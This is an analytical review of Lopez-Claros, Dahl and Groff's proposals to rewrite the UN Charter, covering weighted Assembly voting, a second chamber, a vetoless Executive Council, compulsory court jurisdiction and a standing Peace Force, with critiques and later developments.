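# Arthur Lyon Dahl, Augusto Lopez-Claros and Maja Groff's proposals for reforming the United Nations

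## The book and the United Nations it would change

In *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* (2020), Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Lyon Dahl and Maja Groff propose rewriting the Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations and sets the powers of its organs. The UN is now mostly a place where governments negotiate and make recommendations. They want it to make law in a few fields, with courts that can judge any member state and a standing force to back them. States' votes in the General Assembly would carry different weights, and a second chamber would represent citizens. A 24-seat Executive Council without vetoes would replace the Security Council. Every member would pay the UN the same fixed share of its national income. The book's 22 chapters also cover migration, corruption and education, but most of the book depends on the rewritten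 Charter.

### The authors and the origin of the plan

Lopez-Claros directs the Global Governance Forum, a non-profit organisation that works on UN reform. He was previously chief economist at the World Economic Forum and a director at the World Bank. Groff is an international lawyer in The Hague who has worked on multilateral treaties and at international criminal tribunals. Dahl trained as a biologist and specialises in coral reefs and small islands, according to the Global Governance Forum's profile *Arthur Lyon Dahl*. His own curriculum vitae, *Arthur Lyon Dahl*, lists a career at the UN Environment Programme, where he coordinated Earthwatch, the UN's system-wide work on environmental observation, from 1992 to 2000. He then ran the programme's coral reef unit until he retired in August 2002.

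Dahl presented the earliest outline of the plan in a short paper, *UN Charter revision as the foundation for peace* (2017), at a round table in Belgrade on 27 October 2017. He described the paper as part of a joint project with Lopez-Claros and Groff that should eventually lead to a book. Although it has almost no numbers, it already contains most of the later design: an Assembly that legislates, an Executive Council, an advisory chamber for civil society, a court with binding jurisdiction, a standing force and some form of international tax.

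Lopez-Claros, Groff and Dahl entered their 2018 essay, which had the same title as the later book, for the New Shape Prize, the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation's competition for new models of global governance. They won, and in January 2019 they wrote the foundation a shorter text with the same title, tying the reforms to global catastrophic risks. Cambridge University Press published the book a year later. The plan changed between the essay and the book. For example, the essay gave states seats in the Assembly by population, while the book gives them votes by a formula that also counts the size of their economies.

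### What binds and what does not

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, so China, with about 1.4 billion people, has the same vote as Nauru, with about 13,000. Most of the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations that members may ignore. The main exceptions are its decisions on the UN's budget and on how much each member owes towards it. By 2018 the Assembly had passed more than 18,000 resolutions, and Lopez-Claros and colleagues judge in the book's chapter *The General Assembly* that the vast majority had no practical effect.

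The General Assembly's recommendations can still influence what states do. The Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a resolution in 1948, and states later negotiated binding treaties based on it. The Assembly also used resolutions to press colonial powers to set dates for independence. It can establish a norm and start the process of making a treaty, but it cannot force a government to comply with either.

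Grenville Clark, an American lawyer who campaigned for a stronger UN in the 1940s, thought the great powers accepted equal votes in the General Assembly because an Assembly on those terms would never have the standing to challenge them. Lopez-Claros and colleagues suspect he was right, but they offer this inference about motives only as the most plausible reading.

The Security Council holds the UN's binding power. It can order sanctions or the use of force, and every UN member must comply. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the Assembly elects for two-year terms. Any one of the permanent members can veto a decision. Between 1946 and 1970 they cast 119 vetoes, 108 of them Soviet. Most of the early ones kept new countries out of the UN. The United States first used its veto in 1970. In 1950 the Assembly passed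 a resolution called "Uniting for Peace", which lets it take up a threat to the peace when a veto has stopped the Council. Even then, the Assembly can only recommend that members act.

The International Court of Justice, in The Hague, decides disputes between states. Its judgments bind the states in a case, but it has no general compulsory jurisdiction, so it can hear a case only if those states have consented. A state can accept compulsory jurisdiction in advance, but a great many have declined. *Strengthening the Rule of Law World-Wide*, a chapter in the 1995 report of the Commission on Global Governance, an international panel of public figures, says the Court is marginal because this acceptance was optional, with states "free to take it or leave it".

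In Article 43 of the Charter, the members also undertook to make armed forces available at the Council's call, under agreements that they would negotiate "as soon as possible". They never concluded any. UN peacekeeping, which the Charter does not mention, developed in the absence of these forces and relies on troops that governments choose to lend for each mission.

The UN is funded by assessed contributions, which the Assembly requires each member state to pay, and by voluntary funding, which governments, mostly wealthy ones, give on top, usually for an agency or project they choose. Both the burden and the influence are uneven. In their January 2019 text, Lopez-Claros and colleagues put the ten largest contributors' share of the budget at 70 percent. Members are legally required to pay their assessments, but they run up large arrears.

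### The argument from national government

Hardly anyone disputes that a country needs a legislature to pass laws, an executive to carry them out and courts to interpret them. Where these institutions fail, people tend to stay poor and unsafe. In the book's opening chapter, *The Challenges of the 21st Century*, Lopez-Claros and colleagues ask why the same should not hold between countries. They think a competent government can no longer deal with most public problems on its own, as it could when those problems stayed inside borders. Capital, greenhouse gases and refugees cross borders, so a government acting alone achieves less with its policies than it once did, and several governments acting together could recover much of the lost effect.

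Governments already act together by treaty, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and most treaties let them leave. Dahl, Lopez-Claros and Groff give the example of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. It took eight years to enter into force, the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2012. Dahl compares this to taxation, saying that no tax system would work if people could choose whether to pay. The three therefore propose giving the UN the parts that a national government has, with an Assembly that can pass binding law, a council to execute it, courts whose jurisdiction states cannot refuse, and the means of enforcement.

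Kyoto also gives reason to doubt that states would accept these reforms, though. A government that would not join a treaty with modest targets has even more reason to refuse a Charter under which other states could outvote it. The comparison with national government is good evidence of what a world legislature would be useful for, but much weaker evidence that states would agree to have one. National institutions mostly took hold where one authority already had far more force than anyone it governed, and nobody has that advantage over the United States or China.

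Dahl, Lopez-Claros and Groff's best reply to those who call their plan impossible is the European Union, whose members gave up powers voluntarily and in stages. They point out that such a union would have been unthinkable in 1938, thirteen years before its first forerunner, the European Coal and Steel Community, was founded. The reply is fair, but it is less reassuring about whether this could work on a global scale, since the Community's founders were six neighbouring democracies that had just come through a ruinous war. Even in an endorsement printed in the book's front matter, the Harvard economist Richard Cooper calls its aims "desirable objectives, not yet feasible" in a world of nationalistic states.

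Rwanda supports the argument less well than Dahl, Lopez-Claros and Groff suggest. They attribute the world's failure to stop the killing of close to a million people there in 1994 to a lack of international institutions with the power and jurisdiction to act. But the Security Council had the legal power, and UN peacekeepers were already in the country. In April 1994 the Council voted to withdraw most of them. The obstacle was that governments were unwilling to send soldiers. A standing UN force would remove that obstacle, but somebody would still have to vote to use it.

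Dahl, Lopez-Claros and Groff also tell readers who care most about national independence that states have already lost much of what people value in sovereignty, such as security or control over the economy. They argue that international law with real enforcement would protect a state's autonomy better than its own army can, just as the rule of law protects a citizen better than self-defence does. This argument is quite persuasive for a small country with a strong neighbour. The permanent members of the Security Council have much less to gain, because they can already defend themselves and veto resolutions they dislike.

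### Limited powers

In the 2018 essay, Lopez-Claros and colleagues confine the Assembly's lawmaking mainly to peace and security and the management of the global environment, so the reformed United Nations would not be a world government with general authority. The revised Charter would list the powers that states hand over and those they keep. Beyond the powers handed over, the Assembly could still make recommendations, as it does now, and specialised agencies would keep their work, including the surveillance of the world's financial system. Lopez-Claros and colleagues borrow the principle of subsidiarity from the European Union: a decision belongs at the lowest level of government that can deal with the problem.

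Dahl writes that the limits matter because dictators and special interests have captured many national governments, and people legitimately fear the same thing on a larger scale. Besides the narrow remit, he proposes other safeguards: more representative and accountable decision-making, a bill of individual rights, and a declaration of the rights and responsibilities of nations. His own list of global matters covers the settlement of disputes, peacekeeping, protection of the global environment, and places that belong to no state, such as the high seas.

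Limiting legislation to security and the environment would still leave the United Nations with broad powers. A body that manages the climate has to decide how much coal and oil each country may burn, and security in this plan includes disarmament down to what a state needs for internal order. Under the 2018 essay, the Assembly could also take on further legislative powers in steps, with a review every five years. The proposed human rights tribunal would judge how governments treat their own citizens, which falls outside both fields. A great deal would therefore depend on who decides whether a given law is within the permitted fields, presumably the International Court of Justice, with its new compulsory jurisdiction.

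### The risks behind the proposal

Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) base their case for such a step on what they expect to happen without it, and their environmental evidence is the most developed. They report in the opening chapter that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had grown by an average of 2 percent a year since 1990 and reached a record in 2018. Keeping warming below 2°C would mean leaving about 80 percent of existing fossil fuel reserves in the ground. No institution can make countries or companies give up assets on that scale, or decide how to share the loss. The pledges that governments made under the Paris Agreement of 2015 would not hold warming to 1.5°C even if every government kept them.

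On security, they cite the American withdrawal from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the roughly 9,600 nuclear warheads in the military service of nine states, a figure the Arms Control Association published in 2018. They also cite the political scientist Graham Allison, who found that 12 of 16 challenges by a rising power to a ruling one over five hundred years ended in war. Sixteen cases make a small sample, and only the most recent fall in the nuclear age, so the ratio is better treated as a warning than as an estimate of the likelihood of war.

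Their economic worries are debt and inequality. The world has no lender of last resort, and whether the International Monetary Fund rescues a country in crisis depends partly on how the Fund's largest shareholders regard that country. More than 60 percent of the growth in global income between 1988 and 2008 went to the top 5 percent of earners. They also worry about population growth, unemployment, migration and the poor quality of many political leaders.

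Some of these risks support the plan better than others. The atmosphere is the strongest case, because no state can stabilise it alone and each gains by leaving the effort to others. Nuclear weapons are a similar case. Unemployment and inequality within countries help to show that the world is in trouble, but they are little reason for this particular Charter. National governments still have most of the tools for dealing with them, and they lie outside the two fields in which the Assembly would first legislate.

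Dahl, Lopez-Claros and Groff think that either governments will strengthen the UN by agreement, or the survivors of a world war, a financial collapse, a pandemic or a climate disaster will have to build something in its place.

### Two earlier blueprints

Much of the plan goes back to *World Peace through World Law*, which Clark and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor who had attended the conference that adopted the Charter, published in 1958. It supplied the model of a thoroughly revised Charter that gives a world legislature real but narrow powers, backed by a standing force. Lopez-Claros and colleagues still consider it the most detailed work of its kind. Policymakers admired it, but the Cold War continued and its proposals were never adopted.

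The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg's *Transforming the United Nations System* (2013) supplied the voting formula, which averages a state's share of world population, its share of the UN budget and its equal share as one of 193 members. *Oughton's Summary of Schwartzberg's Transforming the UN System* explains that the aim was to make the Assembly's resolutions binding. The votes would have to change first, because 129 states with 8 percent of the world's people can now form a two-thirds majority. The larger states can accept this as long as that majority can only make recommendations.

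## The Assembly, the second chamber and the Executive Council

### The voting formula

In the 2020 book, a state's share of General Assembly votes is the average of three percentages: its share of world population (P), its share of world gross domestic product, or GDP (C), and an equal share for every member (M), which is 1/193, or 0.518 percent.

Share of the vote = (P + C + M) / 3

Schwartzberg, who called for weighted voting in *Revitalizing the United Nations* (2004), measured each economy at market exchange rates in his version of the formula. In *The General Assembly*, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff calculate half of the GDP share at market rates and half at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. The change helps poorer states, where prices are lower. In 2017, the average Indian's yearly income was $1,976 at the market rate but about $7,194 at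 purchasing power parity.

With 2017 figures, China gets (18.515 + 16.947 + 0.518) / 3 = 11.993 percent. The United States gets (4.350 + 19.981 + 0.518) / 3 = 8.283 percent, and Lesotho gets (0.030 + 0.004 + 0.518) / 3 = 0.184 percent. Nearly all of Lesotho's share comes from the equal part. Every member gets at least a third of 0.518, or about 0.173 percent, even one with hardly any people or output, such as Nauru.

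The table compares these shares with an updated version of the weights that Clark and Sohn proposed. All figures are percentages.

| State | Population | GDP | Vote under the book's formula | Vote under Clark and Sohn, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.515 | 16.947 | 11.993 | 5.277 |
| United States | 4.350 | 19.981 | 8.283 | 5.277 |
| India | 17.885 | 5.404 | 7.936 | 5.277 |
| Japan | 1.693 | 5.238 | 2.483 | 1.319 |
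| Indonesia | 3.526 | 1.932 | 1.992 | 2.639 |
| Brazil | 2.795 | 2.588 | 1.967 | 2.639 |
| Germany | 1.104 | 3.990 | 1.871 | 1.319 |
| Russia | 1.930 | 2.592 | 1.680 | 1.319 |
| United Kingdom | 0.882 | 2.817 | 1.406 | 0.660 |
| Nigeria | 2.549 | 0.683 | 1.250 | 2.639 |
| Lesotho | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.184 | 0.264 |

Clark and Sohn grouped states by population and gave every state in a group the same number of seats. The largest states, China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States, each had 30 of the 568 seats, far fewer than they would have had in proportion to their populations. Clark and Sohn did not base seats on wealth because they thought it would bring in "uncertain and invidious distinctions".

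The 2018 essay followed them. It proposed an Assembly of up to 758 representatives, with 40 for each of the three largest states and one for each of the 40 smallest. The last column of the table shows that Assembly's seats as percentages. In a note to the essay, Lopez-Claros and colleagues reported that they had tried including GDP and found the result top-heavy. They included it in the book anyway. The three largest states' combined share rose from 16 to 28 percent, and Nigeria lost more than half the votes the essay would have given it.

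### Objections to the formula

Counting GDP gives a person in a rich country more weight than a person in a poor one. Canada would have 0.919 percent of the votes and Ethiopia 0.683 percent, although Ethiopia has almost three times as many people. Lopez-Claros and colleagues accept that one could call this fundamentally unjust. They keep GDP because it tracks what each state would pay into the budget, and because they think countries will never let the Assembly make law unless votes broadly match size. They are probably right about the large contributors, but their argument is about bargaining power and doesn't show that the weighting is fair.

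In another chapter of the book, *UN Executive Council*, they cite the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund as evidence that weighted voting generally works well. However, *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a World Inequality Lab working paper, finds that around 70 percent of the two institutions' funds go to countries aligned with the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, while UN funding shows no such pattern. This doesn't establish that the Assembly would have the same bias, since GDP would make up only a third of its voting formula and it would not be a lender. But the Assembly would control the UN's budget, so its larger economies would have some of the same opportunity to favour countries aligned with them.

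A state would also gain votes if its population and economy grew faster than the world average, which is awkward in a plan meant to protect the environment. Lopez-Claros and colleagues consider this concern legitimate and describe the formula as transitional, to be replaced when better measures of human welfare and sustainability exist.

The equal share favours microstates. One citizen of Nauru now has about 106,000 times the voting weight of one citizen of China, and the formula would cut that to about 1,500 times. Lopez-Claros and colleagues compare the equal share with the US Senate, where a citizen of Wyoming has 70 times the voting weight of a Californian. They also note that equal votes reward countries for splitting up, as when Czechoslovakia became two states in 1993 and doubled its votes. They keep the equal share partly because small nations bring perspectives that a majority might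 miss, and partly to entice them to vote for the reform.

That inducement may be too small. Every state now has 0.518 percent of the vote, and according to the book's annex, *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly*, only 33 states would end up with more, while the other 160 would have less. Africa's 54 members would go from 28 percent of the votes to about 16. A Charter amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the members, so most of those 160 states would have to vote for it. Lopez-Claros and colleagues expect the rule of law and collective security to make up for the loss. A smaller share of the vote may also be worth more if the Assembly can make law instead of only recommendations, but the laws would bind the small states too.

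Allocating votes by population alone would have the opposite problem, because China and India together have 36 percent of the world's people and could block any decision that needed two-thirds. Averaging reduces their combined share to 20 percent. However, Lopez-Claros and colleagues would partly restore this blocking power by requiring, on some sensitive issues, the votes of at least two-thirds of the representatives of the 19 most populous nations. By the annex figures, China and either India or the United States would together have well over a third of those representatives, so either pair could block a decision.

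### Laws and elections

The book's revised Articles 9 to 11 of the Charter update a draft by Clark and Sohn. They would let the Assembly pass laws that bind member states and the people in them. The articles list the fields for these laws as disarmament (including the control of nuclear energy and the use of outer space), the UN's own military forces, and the rules for sanctions and other measures against threats to peace. The Assembly could also define offences by individuals, such as an official's part in an attack on another country, and heads of state would have no immunity.

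These articles cover only peace and security. Lopez-Claros and colleagues note that the environment will need a similar article but don't draft one, although a world legislature would be most useful in that field. An environmental article would also be harder to write, because a law on greenhouse gases could reach into almost any part of an economy, while a disarmament law can list the weapons it covers.

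A member that thought a law went beyond the Assembly's powers could appeal to the International Court of Justice, but it would have to obey the law in the meantime unless the Assembly or the Court allowed otherwise. This rule would prevent a government from putting off disarmament for years by litigating. However, a government might have to destroy weapons under a law that the Court later struck down, and it could not easily replace them.

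The articles also cover states outside the UN. If such a state refused to sign an agreement to follow the disarmament plan, the Assembly would decide on measures to carry out the plan on that state's territory. This is hard to reconcile with a system that otherwise relies on states agreeing to join, but it follows from the aim of disarmament, since few governments would disarm while a neighbour kept its weapons.

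Each state would have representatives in proportion to its share of the vote, for four-year terms and at most three of them. Citizens would come to elect them in three stages:

- For the first eight years, national legislatures would choose the representatives. Where a country has no legislature, the government would choose them after consultation.
- For the next eight years, voters would elect at least half of each country's representatives. A country with only one could still leave the choice to its legislature.
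- From the seventeenth year, voters would elect all of them.

The Assembly could postpone the second and third stages by up to four years each if two-thirds of all representatives voted to do so. An impartial international board would have to certify each election as free and fair before the winners could take their seats.

Many governments do not hold elections that such a board could certify. *The General Assembly* replies that a consensus had been emerging since the 1990s that democracy might be the only workable form of society. That view was common at the time, but it is a poor basis for a timetable. If China held no free elections by the seventeenth year, the board would have to turn away the Assembly's largest delegation or certify a vote that was not free. An Assembly without China would have little chance of governing the climate or disarmament.

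A problem in the earlier stages is that China's 12 percent of the seats could count for more than the same number spread across several democracies. Representatives would vote as individuals, so a freely elected delegation would probably split along party lines, as national delegations do in the European Parliament, while a delegation picked by an authoritarian government would probably vote as one.

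### The second chamber in its three versions

The 2018 essay proposes a second chamber for civil society. Representatives of accredited non-governmental organisations (NGOs) would sit in it and represent issues such as human rights or corruption instead of states. The chamber would begin as an advisory body and could later join the Assembly in a two-chamber world legislature. This is the most doubtful part of the essay, because the public would not elect the chamber's members even when they were making law.

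In *Reforming the Central Institutions of the United Nations*, the part of their book that covers the main UN bodies, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) divide the idea of a second chamber between a World Parliamentary Assembly and a Chamber of Civil Society.

At first, most members of the World Parliamentary Assembly would be national parliamentarians chosen by their colleagues, preferably by secret ballot. A country could send distinguished citizens instead, hold direct elections, or stay out. Members would serve at most two four-year terms and have legal protection against retaliation by their own governments. There would be a quota of about 40 percent for women. To set each state's number of seats, Lopez-Claros and colleagues divide its share of the vote by the smallest share, 0.173, and round the result. China gets 69 of the 567 seats, the United States 48, India 46 and Japan 14, while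 107 countries get one each.

The second chamber would only advise the General Assembly, so it could start long before any change to the Charter. Article 22 lets the General Assembly create subsidiary bodies, probably by a two-thirds vote in this case, and no state could veto the decision. Alternatively, some 30 states could found the chamber by a separate treaty. The model is the European Parliament, which began in 1958 with 142 national parliamentarians, was first directly elected in 1979 and now shares in making most European law. However, national governments gave it those powers one treaty at a time, within a union they had already agreed to build.

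Jeffrey Laurenti, a writer on UN affairs, thinks a world parliament is unworkable because many states are undemocratic and their delegates would spoil its democratic character. Close to 32 percent of the countries in *The Economist*'s 2018 democracy index had authoritarian governments. Lopez-Claros and colleagues answer that the same mixture of democracies and undemocratic states did not prevent the founding of the UN, and that the parliament could work as long as most of its members came from democracies. This is a good answer for an advisory body, where a bloc of obedient delegates can do little harm, but it would be less convincing if the parliament could pass laws.

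Lopez-Claros and colleagues put off the question of whether the second chamber should ever legislate until the General Assembly is itself legislating. By then citizens might be electing the General Assembly too, with almost the same weights, and the second chamber would largely duplicate it. The second chamber would have more of a purpose under a change they suggest after 16 years, which would base each state's seats on the square root of its population in millions, with a minimum of one seat. China and India together would then have just over 9 percent of the chamber's 796 seats, compared with 20 percent of the votes in the General Assembly. A law that had to pass both bodies would need support from large economies in the General Assembly and from many states with middle-sized populations in the second chamber.

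The Chamber of Civil Society is closer to the essay's version, but in the book it has only an advisory role. It would have 700 to 800 members drawn from NGOs, about 5,000 of which already have consultative status at the UN. Members could be chosen through accreditation, by an independent committee of experts or by popular vote. The book makes no firm choice among these methods. The choice matters because organisations with money and offices in New York or Geneva would find accreditation much easier than other organisations would.

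### The Executive Council

The Executive Council would have 24 seats. The United States, China, India, Russia and the European Union would each have their own seat, and all other members would share the remaining 19 in regional groups. Each seat would carry the combined Assembly votes of the states it represents. The 2018 essay instead proposed that the Assembly elect the Council, except for permanent seats for the three most populous states, and that each Council member have one vote.

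The Council's work would be mostly managerial. It would supervise the UN's agencies and propose merging overlapping treaties, such as the four conventions on chemicals and hazardous waste. Primary responsibility for peace would move to the Assembly. Lopez-Claros and colleagues admit that the Assembly may be too cumbersome to respond quickly in a crisis, so they would add a small expert body, supervised by the Council, to recommend early action. Whoever can act in the first days of a war tends to determine its course, so the Council might keep more of the Security Council's old role than the plan intends.

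*UN Executive Council* gives an example of a shared seat. Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay would rotate one seat, perhaps every two years, and the country holding the seat would decide how to vote if they disagreed. Their combined voting share is 2.086 percent and Uruguay's own is 0.210 percent, so Uruguay could cast about ten times its own share of the vote against the wishes of the other five. With two-year terms, each country would wait ten years between turns.

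The formula alone would not give Russia its own seat, since Japan, Indonesia and Brazil all have larger shares and must join a group. Lopez-Claros and colleagues call the seat largely symbolic, a recognition of Russia's former status.

The book gives the European Union 14.374 percent. That figure includes the United Kingdom, which left in January 2020, the month the book came out. The 19 shared seats are for "161 members", which is what remains of the 193 after subtracting the four states with their own seats and a Union of 28. The figure also appears to be wrong, because the 28 states' shares in the book's annex add up to 13.54 percent. Without the United Kingdom they add up to 12.14 percent, still slightly more than China's share. More than a third of the 12.14 percent comes from counting the Union as 27 states in the part of the formula that treats all states equally. A single country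 with the same population and output would have about 7.6 percent.

### Who could block a decision

Important matters on the Executive Council would need two-thirds of the voting power, so any group with more than a third could block them. The European Union, China and the United States could do so together with 34.7 percent if the United Kingdom is counted in the Union, as it is in the book. Without the United Kingdom, they would have 32.4 percent and need one more seat, and even Russia's would be enough. China, the United States and India would have 28.2 percent and need about two regional seats of average size, at roughly 3 percent each.

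Eleven average regional seats could also block a decision. All 19 regional seats together have about 58 percent of the vote, so they could not carry an important decision without China, the European Union or two of the other three single seats. The voting rule therefore protects the largest members fairly well as a group, but none of them could block a decision alone, as a permanent member can now. The United Kingdom and France would lose the most, since each would go from having a veto to having about 1.4 percent of the vote, the United Kingdom in a regional group's seat and France in the European Union's. Russia would have 1.680 percent but keep its own seat.

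Lopez-Claros and colleagues suggest that an important decision might also need a majority of the eight most populous members and a majority of the other 16. The essay had the same requirement, on top of 16 votes out of 24. This requirement would make decisions much easier to block, because any four of the eight could stop one whatever their combined weight.

### Rival plans for the Security Council

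Schwartzberg would also give seats to 12 regions, each with a weighted vote, but he would phase out the veto. For the first five years, two permanent members would be needed to block a decision, then three, then four. The permanent members would give up less at the start, and they would have several chances to halt the phase-out before it was complete.

The Quincy Institute's *A Reformed U.N. Security Council for a Post-Unipolar Era* (2024), which drew on a project with more than 100 experts from over 40 countries, proposes a Council of 23 that keeps its current permanent members. The General Assembly would elect three more permanent members, from Asia, Africa and Latin America. It would also elect 20 "semi-permanent" states to share five seats, each serving two years in every eight. The remaining ten seats would go to other member states. A veto would stand if at least one other Council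 member also voted against the resolution. Otherwise, two-thirds of the Assembly could overturn it.

This plan would change less than the Executive Council would. A permanent member with one dependable ally on the Council would keep its veto almost intact, so many of the deadlocks that Lopez-Claros and colleagues complain about would continue. But this plan offers something to most of the states that have been asking for seats, whereas the book's plan offers no African or Latin American country its own seat and leaves Japan in a regional group and Germany inside the European Union's seat.

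Even modest changes have stalled. In July 2026 the Assembly again carried negotiations on Security Council reform over to its next session, according to IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026). In September Brazil, Germany, India and Japan renewed their demand for more permanent and elected seats, after what Open Magazine's *18 Years of Talks, No Reform* (2026) counts as 18 years of stalled talks. In October India's ambassador argued that new permanent members without a veto would be second-class, according to The New Indian Express' *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be ‘second-class’* (2026).

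No member of the Executive Council would have a veto, which would meet India's objection, and India would have the fourth-largest vote. Brazil, Germany and Japan, which have been asking for permanent seats alongside India, would have much less reason to accept the Council.

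## The courts and the International Peace Force

### Compulsory jurisdiction

If the Assembly is to pass binding laws, someone has to interpret them and decide whether a state has broken them. *Strengthening the International Rule of Law* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) proposes giving this work to the existing International Court of Justice, which would have compulsory jurisdiction over every UN member, so one state could take another to court without the other's consent.

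The Court would hear any dispute over the interpretation or enforcement of international law, including the revised Charter, and could review the Executive Council's decisions. States would first have to try to settle the dispute by other means. The present Charter lists negotiation, mediation, arbitration and other methods, and lets states choose among them. Lopez-Claros and colleagues would add rules on the order and timing of these methods, and perhaps a mediation commission whose recommendations would be binding only if the parties consented. If these steps failed or were unsuitable, the Assembly or the Council could send the dispute to the Court, even if neither party agreed.

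One of their models is the World Trade Organization, where a complaint goes from consultations to an expert panel and then to an appeals body. But the appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. No single state could block appointments to the reformed Court, since the Assembly would elect its 15 judges, possibly from lists drawn up by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. Each judge would serve one term of 9 or 12 years. The permanent members would lose their customary seats on the Court, and a state could no longer appoint its own judge to a case. Lopez-Claros and colleagues cite Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo's *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005) as evidence that judges usually side with their own country.

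When the book came out, 73 states accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026) reports that Iceland's acceptance in February 2026 brought the number to 75. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. The reform would impose the Court's jurisdiction on 118 states that have been free to accept it for decades and have not.

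Many of the 75 have also limited their acceptance. India excludes disputes about armed conflict and self-defence. Since 2023 Canada has required six months' written notice of a case, which presumably gives it time to change the terms of its acceptance before the case begins. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, calls the change an effective withdrawal. But the United Nations counts more than 300 treaties that give the Court compulsory jurisdiction over particular kinds of dispute, so governments do accept such jurisdiction when they know roughly what they might have to defend.

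The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, tried in 2014 to sue all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan could go ahead, because the other six states did not accept the Court's jurisdiction. Under the revised Charter, all nine would have had to answer. The Marshall Islands might still have lost, because the Court narrowly dismissed the three cases in 2016, finding that no legal dispute existed.

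### Enforcing the judgments

The Executive Council would enforce judgments in consultation with the Assembly. It would begin with supervision and dialogue, and could then impose diplomatic and economic sanctions. *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) adds military action by the International Peace Force as a last resort.

At present, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but a permanent member can veto the request. The United States did so in 1986, after the Court had ruled against it in a case over its support for rebels in Nicaragua. It had already announced that it would stop accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Under the plan, it could neither veto enforcement nor withdraw from compulsory jurisdiction. But if the Council treated enforcement as an important matter, which would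 need two-thirds of the voting power, the United States could still block it with allies holding another quarter of the votes, which would be much harder for a small state.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues note that states have complied fairly well with the Court's judgments. Most of those states had agreed in some form to let the Court judge them, so their record is a poor guide to how the other 118 would behave. The threat of force is also hardly credible in an ordinary case, such as a dispute over a fishing boundary, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on sanctions.

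### Criminal justice

The International Criminal Court (ICC), also in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. States join it through a separate treaty, the Rome Statute. It can normally act only if the crime took place in a member state or the suspect is a citizen of one, and only if national courts do not genuinely prosecute. The Security Council can also refer cases from other countries. By the book's count, 122 states had joined, but China, India, Russia and the United States had not.

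The revised Charter would make every UN member accept the ICC's jurisdiction, help its investigators and carry out its arrest warrants, with sanctions for those that refused. The Executive Council could refer cases to the court with the Assembly's authorisation.

Getting suspects arrested has been one of the ICC's main difficulties. When Lopez-Claros and colleagues wrote, its 45 public indictments had led to eight convictions, four of them for contempt of court, and at least 15 suspects were still free. One was Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan. The Security Council had referred the Darfur case to the ICC but never secured his arrest. A duty to cooperate would help only if the Executive Council were willing to punish states that ignored it. Lopez-Claros and colleagues also mention a proposal by Carla Del Ponte, a former war crimes prosecutor, for a small unit that would make arrests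 itself.

The book proposes extending the ICC's jurisdiction to everyone, but universal membership looks further away now than in 2020. In September 2026 President Trump urged states to abandon the court, and only Nauru (Naoero) heeded the call, according to Arab News' *Only Naoero heeds Trump's call to abandon ICC* (2026). Two months later the legal scholar Mark Kersten wrote, in Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court's jurisdiction* (2026), that members seemed to be preparing to amend the Rome Statute to meet American demands. Kersten was campaigning against such a change and may overstate how close it is, but members were arguing over how much jurisdiction the court should keep.

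Two smaller proposals are for a UN attorney general and a judicial training institute. The Executive Council would appoint the attorney general and the Assembly would confirm the appointment. The attorney general would advise both bodies on whether their plans were lawful and watch over the independence of judges. The idea comes from Clark and Sohn, who also proposed regional attorneys general and a civil police force to inspect for forbidden weapons. Lopez-Claros and colleagues only suggest considering the post, but they support the training institute more firmly. It would possibly come under the Hague Academy of International Law. Judges from different legal traditions often disagree about procedure, and a course at the institute could become a requirement for judges on any of the main international courts.

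### The human rights tribunal

UN committees already hear complaints from individuals under the main human rights treaties, but governments can ignore their decisions. The book proposes an International Human Rights Tribunal whose rulings would bind states, with international oversight of compliance. Accepting the tribunal would be a condition of UN membership.

The book leaves most other details open, including who could bring a case and whether armed groups and companies could be defendants as well as states. Individuals could probably bring cases, since the book's models are the regional human rights courts of Europe, the Americas and Africa. The Swiss government's 2011 proposal for a World Court of Human Rights covered both armed groups and companies, and provided for reparations to victims. The book treats that proposal as a starting point for discussion but does not adopt it.

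The hardest gap to fill is which law the tribunal would apply. There are nine core human rights treaties, and many states have joined only some of them. China, for example, has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. If the tribunal applied only the treaties that a state had ratified, it could enforce little against states that had ratified few, but if it applied all nine to everyone, it would hold states to treaties that they had refused to join. The revised Charter could resolve this with its own list of rights, but the book does not draft one for states.

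The proposals include a separate bill of rights to restrain the UN itself, which would need such limits if it had soldiers and criminal law. A special chamber of the International Court of Justice would interpret the bill. Clark and Sohn's version guarantees a fair trial to anyone accused of breaking UN law, forbids the death penalty and unreasonable searches, and protects freedom of speech and religion.

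Critics of the 2011 proposal thought a world court too expensive, too complicated and too insensitive to cultural differences. The book suggests building the tribunal in stages, leaving as much as possible to national and regional courts, and notes that human rights receive less than 4 percent of the UN's budget. Compliance is probably a bigger problem than money. Russia ignored many judgments of the European Court of Human Rights before its membership ended in 2022, and the states whose citizens most need a tribunal would have the strongest reasons to ignore its judgments too.

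### The Peace Force and Article 42

The International Peace Force would consist of a Standing Force of 600,000 to 1,200,000 full-time professionals and a Reserve of up to 2,400,000. All would be volunteers who declared loyalty to the UN and took no orders from their own governments. Lopez-Claros and colleagues adapt most of the rules from Clark and Sohn.

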